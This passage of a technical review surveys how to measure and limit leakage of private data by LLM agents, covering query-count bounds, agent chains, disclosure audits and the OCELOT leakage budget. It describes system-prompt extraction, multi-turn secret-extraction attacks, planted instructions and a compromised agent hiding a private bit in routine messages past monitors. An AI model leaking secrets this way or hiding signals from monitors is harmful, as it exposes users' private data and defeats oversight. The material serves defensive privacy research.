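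*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests such cases by splitting the clues to a private attribute among several agents, so that no single agent can reveal it. The paper compares two defences. Having each agent reason about what an adversary might be trying to infer reduced leakage, but made the agents noticeably less useful for harmless requests. Having the agents consult each other before answering balanced privacy and usefulness better. A survey of agent privacy, *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), concludes that controls on individual steps address this kind of leakage least.

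An experimenter can avoid the undercount by treating the whole transcript as one output or by giving the decoder all the earlier messages when it reads the latest one. Adding up separate estimates is riskier. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) adds up one InfoNCE estimate per turn, each at most 4.09 bits, and presents the total as a learned score rather than a certified limit.

### The number of queries an attacker needs

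If each reply reveals only a little, a defender may want to know how many replies an attacker has to collect. *Bits Leaked per Query* gives a lower bound for an attacker who accepts an error rate of at most ε:

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I},$$

where I is the information per query about the attacker's target. The bound is wrong as stated. Suppose the target is a yes-or-no fact with even odds, and the model answers truthfully. One query then yields one bit and leaves no error, but for ε = 0.001 the formula demands ten queries. The proof relies on Fano's inequality, which for such a fact shows only that N × I is at least 1 − h(ε), where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. That is never more than one bit.

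The paper also derives a version for a target with K equally likely values, which is sound when the replies are independent given the secret:

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}.$$

For the nine-digit number and an error rate of 10%, the attacker needs at least 26 queries if each leaks one bit, or about 2,600 if each leaks 0.01 bits. The headline formula gives minimums of only 4 and 333, so its bound is too weak for long secrets.

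If the attacker adapts, I must be the most that any query could reveal after any earlier replies. Suppose the number is in a file with one of 1,000 equally likely names. Asking for the name first reveals 10 bits about the name and number together, while first trying to open the file under a guessed name reveals 0.04 bits on average. But an attacker who asks for the name and then opens the file learns 39.9 bits in two queries, about twice the 20 bits that two queries at 10 bits each would reveal.

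*Bits Leaked per Query* tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, all since replaced by newer ones. Attackers tried to extract hidden system prompts, obtain harmful answers and recover text that a model had supposedly unlearned. They needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw the token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the full reasoning text. For attackers who adapted to the replies, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated information leaked per query. This relationship did not appear for attackers who used a fixed approach.

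These results support hiding token probabilities and reasoning text from outsiders, but they don't establish how many queries are safe. The experiments estimated information about whether an attack had succeeded, which is at most one bit per query, rather than information about the hidden text. The estimators also return noisy lower bounds, and if the true value is higher, an attacker needs fewer queries than the formula predicts.

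### A chain of agents with separate secrets

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analyse agents that work in sequence. Agent i has its own secret S<sub>i</sub>, receives the previous agent's output and produces an output O<sub>i</sub> for the next. The observer sees only the final output, O<sub>N</sub>. If each agent's output carries at most ε<sub>i</sub> bits about its own secret, they prove that

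$$I(S_1,\dots,S_N;\,O_N) \;\le\; \varepsilon_N + 2\,\varepsilon_{N-1} + 4\,\varepsilon_{N-2} + \dots + 2^{N-1}\varepsilon_1.$$

In this formula, an agent's contribution doubles with every agent that follows. Five agents with a limit of 0.1 bits each could together leak up to 3.1 bits. The authors conclude that local limits can't control the leakage of a long chain.

The doubling comes from the proof rather than from the agents. The theorem assumes that the secrets are independent of each other and that earlier secrets affect an agent only through the output it receives. Under these assumptions, the chain rule gives

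$$I(O_i;S_1,\dots,S_i) = I(O_i;S_i) + I(O_i;S_1,\dots,S_{i-1} \mid S_i) \le \varepsilon_i + I(O_{i-1};S_1,\dots,S_{i-1}).$$

Applying an inequality from the paper's own proof repeatedly along the chain shows that the total leakage is at most the plain sum of the ε<sub>i</sub>, which is 0.5 bits for the five agents. The data-processing inequality also rules out amplification for any one secret, since later agents can't reveal more about the first agent's secret than that agent's output contained.

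The assumptions are a bigger concern than the doubling. Agents that serve the same person often hold related data, such as a calendar and a mailbox that both mention an interview. The bound also doesn't cover an observer who receives outputs from several agents, such as the person who learned both the staff number and the name.

To reduce leakage, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri add a penalty to the training objective:

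$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i\, \hat I(O_i;S_i),$$

where Î is an estimate from MINE and β<sub>i</sub> sets the weight of privacy for agent i. Training alternates between improving the critic's estimate and changing the agents to lower it. The experiments used small models, with up to 7 billion parameters, that were already old in 2026. The secrets were things like private prompts and internal routing information. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with the value for ordinary training first and the value with the penalty second.

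| Agents | Average estimated information per agent | Adversary infers the secret | Correct on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 → 0.06 | 58% → 19% | 95% → 89% |
| 3 | 0.70 → 0.08 | 67% → 22% | 93% → 87% |
| 4 | 0.90 → 0.10 | 74% → 26% | 90% → 84% |
| 5 | 1.05 → 0.14 | 79% → 30% | 87% → 81% |

The penalty reduced the estimated information by 87–89% and lowered accuracy by six percentage points. The adversary's lower success is better evidence of reduced leakage than the MINE estimate, because training directly pushes down that estimate and an agent could learn to lower it without leaking less. Applying the penalty only to the early agents also helped, but less than applying it to all agents.

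The first column averages the information that each agent's output carries about that agent's own secret. Without the penalty, this average rises from 0.49 to 1.05, which Asif and Mohammadi Amiri take as support for their amplification bound. But these per-agent amounts are inputs to the bound, which limits the leakage from the final output, and the column doesn't measure that leakage. The rise shows that individual agents leaked more in longer chains, perhaps because the added agents had different roles.

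### Watching messages without the private data

An auditor who monitors messages between agents often can't see the private data behind them. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* that such an auditor generally can't determine the leakage, even with perfect knowledge of how often each message occurs. Suppose half of an agent's emails open with "Hi" and half with "Hello". The agent may be choosing at random, or the greeting may depend on whether the access code is even. The frequencies are the same in both cases, but the first leaks nothing and the second leaks one bit. The frequencies give the auditor the column totals of the channel table, weighted by the prior, but not its rows.

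They demonstrated this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, which had to send invented incident reports to one of 16 destinations. The private state was one administrative bit in each report that the task didn't require. They estimated leakage from how often a decoder's output matched this bit, and got 0.003 bits for an honest sender and 1.00 bit for a compromised one. The decoder recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds with the compromised sender. That sender still routed 98.6% of reports correctly, compared with 98.9% for the honest one. Monitors that looked for general irregularities in the messages did no better than chance.

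Restricting the messages worked better than monitoring them. When software replaced each message with a standard form that named only the destination, the receiving agent made the same decisions. There are 16 destinations, so the form could carry up to four bits. But the correct destination depends only on the part of the report that the task needs, so the administrative bit can affect only the routing errors. Pandey and colleagues prove that the leakage of an evenly distributed private bit, given the task data, is at most twice the routing error rate, which gives a bound of 0.028 bits in their test.

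### Two audits that count disclosures

Many agent audits measure how often an attack succeeds rather than how many bits leak. Evertz and colleagues placed a secret string in an agent's email, notes, calendar or cloud storage, and counted a leak only if the string appeared word for word in an output. They tested ten agents, built on 2024 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, in 20 tool combinations.

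All ten agents leaked under attack. A direct request for the secret succeeded in 1–7% of attempts on most agents and in 39% on Llama 3.1 70B. Attacks raised these rates by factors of 1.3 to 8, and defences made attacks less successful by factors of 1.5 to 2.7. Access to tools increased leakage. Attacks extracted the secret from Llama 3.1 70B in 22.4% of attempts when it was in the system prompt and the model had no tools, and in 63.0% when it was in a single tool that the model could use.

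In the test without tools, the secret was a random four-digit code, which contains 13.3 bits of information. If the observer can recognise the code in a reply, a success rate of 22.4% corresponds to a min-entropy leakage of at least 11.1 bits.

A rate of zero can't be converted in the same way. Evertz and colleagues also asked two models 100 harmless questions each, and neither ever stated its code. That result doesn't rule out the leaks that Fairoze and colleagues later found in harmless replies, because their decoders could recover a code that the text never states. The definition of a leak also requires the whole string to appear in a single message, so an agent that revealed two digits in one email and two in the next would not count as leaking.

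*Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) covers longer conversations and counts inferred facts as leaks. An LLM adversary talks for up to 100 turns to an agent that has a person's medical record or calendar and instructions about what it may disclose. An auditor that knows the true answer checks every turn. It records an explicit leak if the conversation states the protected fact, and an implicit leak if the adversary infers it. In one case, an agent mentioned that a patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the adversary correctly inferred depression.

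With Qwen 2.5 32B on both sides of the conversation, the best adversary obtained a patient's family medical history in 75% of conversations. An existing attack that didn't build on earlier replies succeeded in 15%, even with the same number of attempts. This supports the claim that one-message tests underestimate the risk, although the 75% comes from only 20 patients and the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 91%. With the same strategy, a larger adversary, Llama 3.1 70B, succeeded in 90% of conversations, compared with 55% for a smaller one.

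For implicit leaks, the adversary predicts the fact 20 times from altered versions of the conversation. The auditor counts a success if at least 90% of the predictions agree and match the truth. By this test, the adversary identified mental health conditions in 70% of cases. This rate mixes leakage with the adversary's prior, because common conditions are easy to guess. The adversary can also make a confident wrong prediction and continue until a later one is right, whereas a real observer wouldn't know which prediction to believe. The adversary was wrong about every patient who had no mental health condition, because it tried to diagnose one anyway. An inference advantage, which subtracts false alarms, would have revealed this weakness.

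Das and colleagues also report a measure closer to quantitative information flow, which is the adversary's posterior probability for the true answer minus its prior probability. This difference reached about 0.9 at some point in some conversations without a successful inference, which would count as safe under a success rate. But the probabilities come from one model, and a better observer might learn more from the same text.

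### Early and late turns

The audit also estimated when agents are most likely to disclose a secret. Against an adversary that planned several steps ahead, the estimated chance of a leak per turn peaked after 10 to 20 turns and then declined. Against one that chose each message as it went, the chance was highest at the start. Agents talking to a cooperative user finished their tasks in two to five turns, so a turn limit would have little effect on such users and would stop the adversary that plans ahead before a leak becomes most likely.

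Newer studies of conversations between agents find that disclosures come early. In *Loose Lips* (2026), the leakage rate peaked in the first one or two of six turns for almost every model. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed agents for up to 20 turns. About 62% of first disclosures of a protected value came between the first and third turns, and the study found no evidence of sustained accumulation.

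A count of newly disclosed values can miss the accumulation that the chain rule describes. If an agent narrows down a salary a little in each of 20 messages without ever stating it, the count stays at zero while the observer's uncertainty keeps falling. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) instead measured mutual information over several rounds, in a system where one model questions another about long medical documents. The answers carried more information in the second round than in the first, but later rounds brought no further increase. The questioner was asking questions to complete a task, so this result doesn't show that an observer seeking a secret would also run out of useful questions after two rounds.

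## Enforcing a leakage budget while the agent runs

Most of the methods so far estimate leakage after the agent has sent its outputs. *OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) describes a program that estimates how many bits of secret information each message would leak before the agent sends it. The program keeps a running total for the task and changes or blocks any message that would take the total over a set budget. It runs on the user's computer and checks everything sent to the remote language model or an outside service.

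### How a message gets permission

Suppose the agent is about to send a passenger record to an airline. A local language model, the defender, marks each sensitive part of the draft. It labels the protected field that the part reveals, such as the date of birth, and whether the part states the field or only hints at it. It also judges whether this recipient needs the field, and proposes one of five operations:

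- keep the text unchanged
- generalise it, for example from a date of birth to a year
- replace it with a fixed template that contains nothing secret
- redact it, leaving a visible gap
- drop it altogether.

The intermediate options allow declassification by degrees, where ordinary access rules would either release the field or withhold it.

Xie and Li don't trust the defender, because an attacker may have planted instructions in the text it reads, so fixed code called the verifier makes the decision. The verifier uses a rubric, a set of rules that experts write for each type of task. The rubric specifies which patterns must carry a label, which recipients need which fields, and how many bits each operation on each field counts against the leakage budget. If the defender doesn't label a part that the rubric says must be labeled, the verifier treats it as highly sensitive and allows only redacting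 or dropping it, unless a rule establishes that the recipient needs it. If a part could belong to several fields, the verifier uses the highest of their bit counts.

The cost of the message is

$$\text{cost} = \mu \sum_i c_i,$$

where c<sub>i</sub> is the price of each part and μ is a distrust factor for the recipient. The factor is 1 for a service that the task requires, such as a payment processor, 2 for a semi-trusted recipient that may study what it receives, and 4 for an adversarial one. Recipients that the software can't verify count as adversarial. If the cost fits within the remaining budget, the verifier sends the message and records the cost in a signed log. Otherwise it tries more restrictive operations, and if none of them leaves a useful message, it blocks the message or asks the user.

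### Booking a flight

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to find a flight from San Francisco to Boston and buy it with a saved card. The budget is 4.0 bits. Sending the name unchanged counts as 1.2 bits of leakage, and sending the date of birth unchanged counts as 1.4 bits. Xie and Li state that these values are placeholders. The search request goes to a semi-trusted broker, contains no personal data and uses none of the budget. The purchase requires both fields, so it uses 1 × (1.2 + 1.4) = 2.6 bits, and the verifier allows it.

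If the seller were only semi-trusted, the same record would count as 2 × 2.6 = 5.2 bits and exceed the budget. The verifier could try sending just the year of birth, but the rubric requires the exact name and date for a purchase, so the agent would have to ask the user. The record contains the same information in both cases, but the distrust factor, which is a policy choice, limits a semi-trusted recipient to 2.0 bits of estimated leakage.

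The example leaves out one recipient, the remote language model that plans the purchase. This model runs outside the user's computer, so showing it the name and date is also a release. Even with a factor of 1, that release would add 2.6 bits and bring the total to 5.2. The booking therefore stays within budget only if local software fills in the name and date after the model has proposed the purchase.

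### Setting the prices

To set a price, Xie and Li generate at least 500 messages with known secrets for each combination of operation and field. They apply the operation and show the result to proxy observers, the language models Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5 27B. Each proxy assigns a probability to every value on a list, and its gain is

$$\log_2 \frac{\max_s \hat P(s \mid \text{altered text})}{\max_s P(s)}.$$

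This is min-entropy leakage for a single output, with the proxy's probabilities in place of the true posterior. The amount deducted from the leakage budget is an upper 95% confidence bound on the larger of the two proxies' gains.

If a value has n equally likely possibilities, an observer who can read it learns log₂(n) bits. A person born within a known 40-year period has about 14,600 possible dates of birth, which gives the following amounts of leakage.

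| What the agent sends | Required service | Semi-trusted recipient | Adversarial recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 13.8 bits | 27.7 bits | 55.3 bits |
| Year of birth | 5.3 bits | 10.6 bits | 21.3 bits |
| Decade of birth | 2.0 bits | 4.0 bits | 8.0 bits |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

By this calculation, the date alone would put the airline purchase over a 4-bit budget. A figure of 1.4 bits would be right for a readable date only if the observer had fewer than three possible dates. The paper explains how to find the actual leakage figures but doesn't list them by field. Its verifier also checks leakage with a second estimate that allows at most 16 values per variable. With 16 equally likely values, full disclosure leaks exactly 4 bits, so a 4-bit budget would permit it.

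The gain also depends on how confident the proxy is, whether or not its guess is correct. Some of the decoders that Fairoze and colleagues trained were right but unsure. If a proxy gives the right value a probability of 50% when the text supports near certainty, the leakage estimate is about one bit too low.

### Three guarantees

The first of Xie and Li's three separate claims is that the recorded total never exceeds the budget. The verifier adds up the assigned leakage values before it sends anything, so this holds even if an attacker controls the defender. But it would also hold if every assigned value were zero, so it doesn't limit what an observer learns.

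The second claim is that the amounts counted against the budget cover what the proxies can infer, apart from a measured rate of errors. One error occurs when the defender assigns a part to the wrong field and the verifier doesn't detect the mistake. Attacks designed to cause this succeeded 1.7% of the time. The amount counted for a release can also be too low, which happened for 3.4% of releases when the proxies used for calibration made the guesses.

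The third claim, real privacy, holds only if the proxies infer at least as much as the true observer. Xie and Li offer no proof, and argue that no defence can prove a limit against an observer with unlimited computing power and arbitrary background knowledge. This is too pessimistic in general, because a yes-or-no answer sent at a fixed time leaks at most one bit to any observer. Their argument does apply when a proxy estimates the leakage of free text.

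To test the third claim, they measured leakage with two stronger models, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On a separate test, these models identified secrets in 84% and 86% of cases, compared with 71% and 73% for the calibration models. Against the stronger models, the leakage estimates were too low for 7.9% of releases, by an average of 0.06 bits. Adding a safety margin and using the verifier's second estimate reduced this share to 4.7%.

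Unchanged card tokens and dates of birth were among the worst cases. This is odd, because anyone who can read an unchanged date learns it completely, so a stronger reader can't learn more. The leakage estimates may therefore partly reflect how the models state their confidence.

### Checking the comparison

Xie and Li tested OCELOT on their own set of 500 synthetic tasks, averaging 14.3 steps, and on four benchmarks from other groups. They compared it with five existing defences. Several of their descriptions don't match the original papers.

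*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 246 web tasks in which GPT-4o judges whether the agent disclosed unnecessary private data. The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict and does not estimate how much a release improves an observer's guess at the secret.

FlexGuard moderates harmful content such as violence and hate speech, and personal data is only one of its seven risk categories (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), although Xie and Li call it a privacy filter based on contextual integrity. PrivacyChecker is a privacy defence. It is designed to leave out or abstract information that fails its check (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Privacy in Action*), despite Xie and Li's objection that its binary verdicts can't make information less specific. With GPT-4o, it reduced the share of cases with a leak from 33.1% to 8.3%.

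The results for RTBAS and CaMeL also differ from earlier reports. Planted instructions succeeded against RTBAS 22.5% of the time in the OCELOT tests. Zhong and colleagues reported that it stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated their policy, though one attack fell outside the policy because it was in text they had labelled as trusted. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request, and another reads untrusted data but cannot change the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed AgentDojo tasks under CaMeL as comparatively modest. Xie and Li report that CaMeL completed only 51.7% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 88.7% for OCELOT, but they give no figure for an unprotected agent.

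The OCELOT paper's descriptions of two other benchmarks also differ from the original papers. It gives ConfAIde eight tiers of difficulty, while *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, describes four. The OCELOT paper cites AgentLeak as evidence that most leakage between agents is cumulative and indirect, but the main finding of *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) is about where leaks occur. Messages between agents leaked protected data in 68.8% of cases and final outputs in 27.2%. AgentLeak has 1,000 scenarios, but Xie and Li report 854, so they may have used a subset.

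The table shows average leakage and task success on OCELOT's own 500 tasks, and the share of runs across all five benchmarks that leaked more than 4 bits. It is weak evidence about the named competitors because some differences could come from adapting the systems to a new test.

| System, as named in the OCELOT paper | Leakage | Task success | Runs over 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCELOT | 0.31 bits | 91.3% | 0% |
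| CaMeL | 0.52 bits | 62.3% | 0% |
| OCELOT with a rule-based defender | 1.07 bits | 81.9% | 0% |
| RTBAS | 1.18 bits | 80.5% | 16.4% |
| AgentDAM with a budget | 1.42 bits | 78.4% | 7.2% |
| PrivacyChecker | 1.97 bits | 86.1% | 37.9% |
| FlexGuard | 2.13 bits | 87.4% | 41.3% |
| AgentDAM | 2.84 bits | 89.8% | 52.6% |

The comparison between the two versions of OCELOT suggests that the trained defender matters a great deal, because the rule-based one missed hints and redacted too much. This comparison doesn't depend on how OCELOT's authors understood other people's systems.

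The leakage figures exclude everything the agent sent to required services. The 0.31 bits therefore do not include the name and date of birth that the airline receives, although these do count towards the budget.

### Zero exceedances

The zero in OCELOT's row is based on 22,585 runs, five for each of 4,517 cases. Nearly a third of the cases are single disclosure decisions from ConfAIde, where little leakage can accumulate. Xie and Li present the zero as confirmation that the arithmetic works.

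Their ablations make this hard to accept. 14.3% of runs exceeded the budget when they removed the rule that treats unlabelled parts as highly sensitive, and 2.1% did when they removed the rubric's required labels. By their theorem, the recorded total can't exceed the budget however bad the labels are, so these figures seem to count leakage as measured by the stronger models. If so, the zero is an empirical result that depends on those models, and it is stronger evidence about privacy than the theorem.

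OCELOT did worse in some other, more realistic tests. On 200 human-written tasks, labelled by annotators who had no part in the rubrics, leakage was 0.61 bits and task success was 85.4%. When eight recipients pooled what they had received, they identified the secret 11.9% of the time, compared with 1.2% for one recipient. OCELOT increased running time by 18% and token use by 40%.

In tasks of up to 50 steps, leakage under most of the other defences rose above 4 bits between steps 18 and 24, while under OCELOT it levelled off near 1 bit. Each task joins shorter AgentLeak scenarios together, so leakage may build up more steadily than in an ordinary long task.

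### Can the prices simply be added?

In the main text, Xie and Li justify adding the leakage values assigned to the parts of a message by assuming that the parts are conditionally independent in the calibration model. In an appendix, they argue that the assumption is unnecessary. The proxies receive everything that earlier operations revealed, so each value covers only the additional gain, and closely related pairs of parts get a joint value.

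Additional gain is the right quantity to add up, but it depends on what the observer has already seen. The rubric has one fixed leakage value for each operation and field, derived from sampled sequences. In the earlier job interview example, where one message gives the staff number and another the name, whichever comes second reveals the secret. A fixed value accounts for this only if it is high enough for the worst history, or if the rubric's author foresaw that pair of messages.

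Errors also add up across parts. Each part's leakage estimate has a 5% allowance for error, so by the appendix's formula, the guarantee for ten parts has only 50% confidence. Xie and Li instead rely on the measured coverage of whole releases, the safety margin and the second estimate.

### What the observer already knows

The default prior is uniform. Xie and Li addressed this concern by recalculating the leakage values with realistic frequencies for each field, which changed the share of covered releases by at most 1.2 percentage points. This result is reassuring for observers who know only population statistics, but a colleague who has already narrowed the possibilities to two needs only one more bit to identify the right one.

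Replacing the uniform prior can make a message's leakage estimate less cautious. Suppose a health condition affects one person in a hundred, and a message raises the probability that Keller has it to 40%. "No condition" is still the best guess, but its probability has fallen from 99% to 60%, so the gain is −0.72 bits. With a uniform prior, the gain from the same message would be 0.98 bits.

A budget in bits can't protect short secrets by itself. A yes-or-no fact with even odds carries one bit, so fully disclosing it to an adversarial recipient counts as 4 × 1 = 4.0 bits, which is just within the budget. The rubric's rule about who needs the fact has to block that message.

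### Leaks outside the marked parts

The verifier counts leakage only from the parts that the defender or the rubric has marked. A secret can also influence the greeting, the length of a message or the choice of numbers in a list, none of which corresponds to a sensitive phrase. Xie and Li argue that gaps in a rubric can only make OCELOT too strict, because OCELOT drops content that the rubric doesn't cover. In their flight example, though, the search request has no marked parts and goes out unchanged.

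OCELOT does have one defence against such leaks. The remote model can't encode a value that it never received, and the verifier counts the bits of secret information in everything the model receives. If that count includes the full value, the same limit applies to whatever the model writes later, by the data-processing inequality. Counting the nine-digit number in full would use 29.9 bits of the budget, so the defender would have to withhold it from the model.

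The verifier's refusals can also leak information if they depend on the secret. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar ledger for messages between agents, including against an attacker who can see such refusals. Each message uses up budget equal to the estimated risk it adds, given everything the agents have already disclosed. Raising the budget from 0.1 to 1.0 units of estimated risk increased task success from 42% to 57%. It also increased the advantage that the best attacker gained from internal messages, from 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

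### The case against paraphrase

OCELOT doesn't offer paraphrase as a privacy operation. Xie and Li reason that a paraphrase either keeps the meaning the task needs, and the leakage with it, or loses that meaning and fails the task.

The argument works when the task needs the secret itself, such as the date of birth on a ticket, but often the task needs less. "Keller is at a job interview on Friday" and "Keller is not free on Friday" work equally well for scheduling a meeting, but only the first mentions the interview. A rewrite can also remove a signal in the greeting while keeping the full meaning. In the MNC paper's experiments, replacing internal messages with short rewritten ones reduced the best attacker's advantage from 32.6 to 6.3 percentage points, while task success fell only from 37.3% to 32.5%.

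A better practical reason to exclude paraphrase is that fixed code can't check what a freely worded sentence reveals, although it can check that a date has become a year. OCELOT's generalise and template operations achieve some of the same reduction in a form the verifier can check.

### Budgets without a proxy

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on leakage that doesn't depend on a proxy's guesses. A small model on the user's computer reads the private document, while a large cloud model receives only what the user has approved, such as the question. The cloud model proposes next tokens with their probabilities. Local software shifts these probabilities towards what the document supports, draws a token, and sends the cloud model only the answer so far.

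For each token, the software subtracts from the budget the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shifted distribution and a reference distribution that doesn't depend on the document. When the budget runs out, the software stops shifting the distribution. This limits the mutual information between the document and everything the cloud receives, given what the user approved, to at most the budget for any prior.

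Restricting what the software sends back is essential. In a common alternative, the local model drafts the text and the cloud model corrects it. The final answers never contained a planted six-digit code, but in 5 of 48 sessions the cloud received the whole code through rejected drafts.

The provable limit gives strong protection only when the budget is very small. A budget of 4 nats (5.8 bits) still allows a 34% chance of guessing a random six-digit code, and reducing that chance to 0.1% requires a budget of 0.006 nats. Yuan and colleagues also tested mathematics problems whose numbers they hid from the cloud, and the small model alone solved 41% of them.

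| Budget | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 16 nats (23 bits) | 2% |
| 32 nats (46 bits) | 7% |
| 64 nats (92 bits) | 53% |
| No limit (72 nats used on average) | 83% |

In one method, the cloud model wrote a program with blanks for the numbers, and the user's computer ran it. This method leaked nothing beyond the approved text and solved 69%. The budget worked better for short answers. On one set of questions about private documents, a budget of 16 nats preserved almost all of the improvement over the cloud model alone.

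*L3M* (2026) proposes tracking leakage more crudely, by counting bytes. An agent that has read payroll data can't leak more about it than the total size of what it read or of what it then sent, whichever is smaller. This overestimates the leakage from long, harmless messages, but it needs no list of secrets or prior. The private side can use less of the budget by choosing from a public menu instead of writing text. Picking one of eight flights then counts as three bits, regardless of how many private files the agent read to make the choice.
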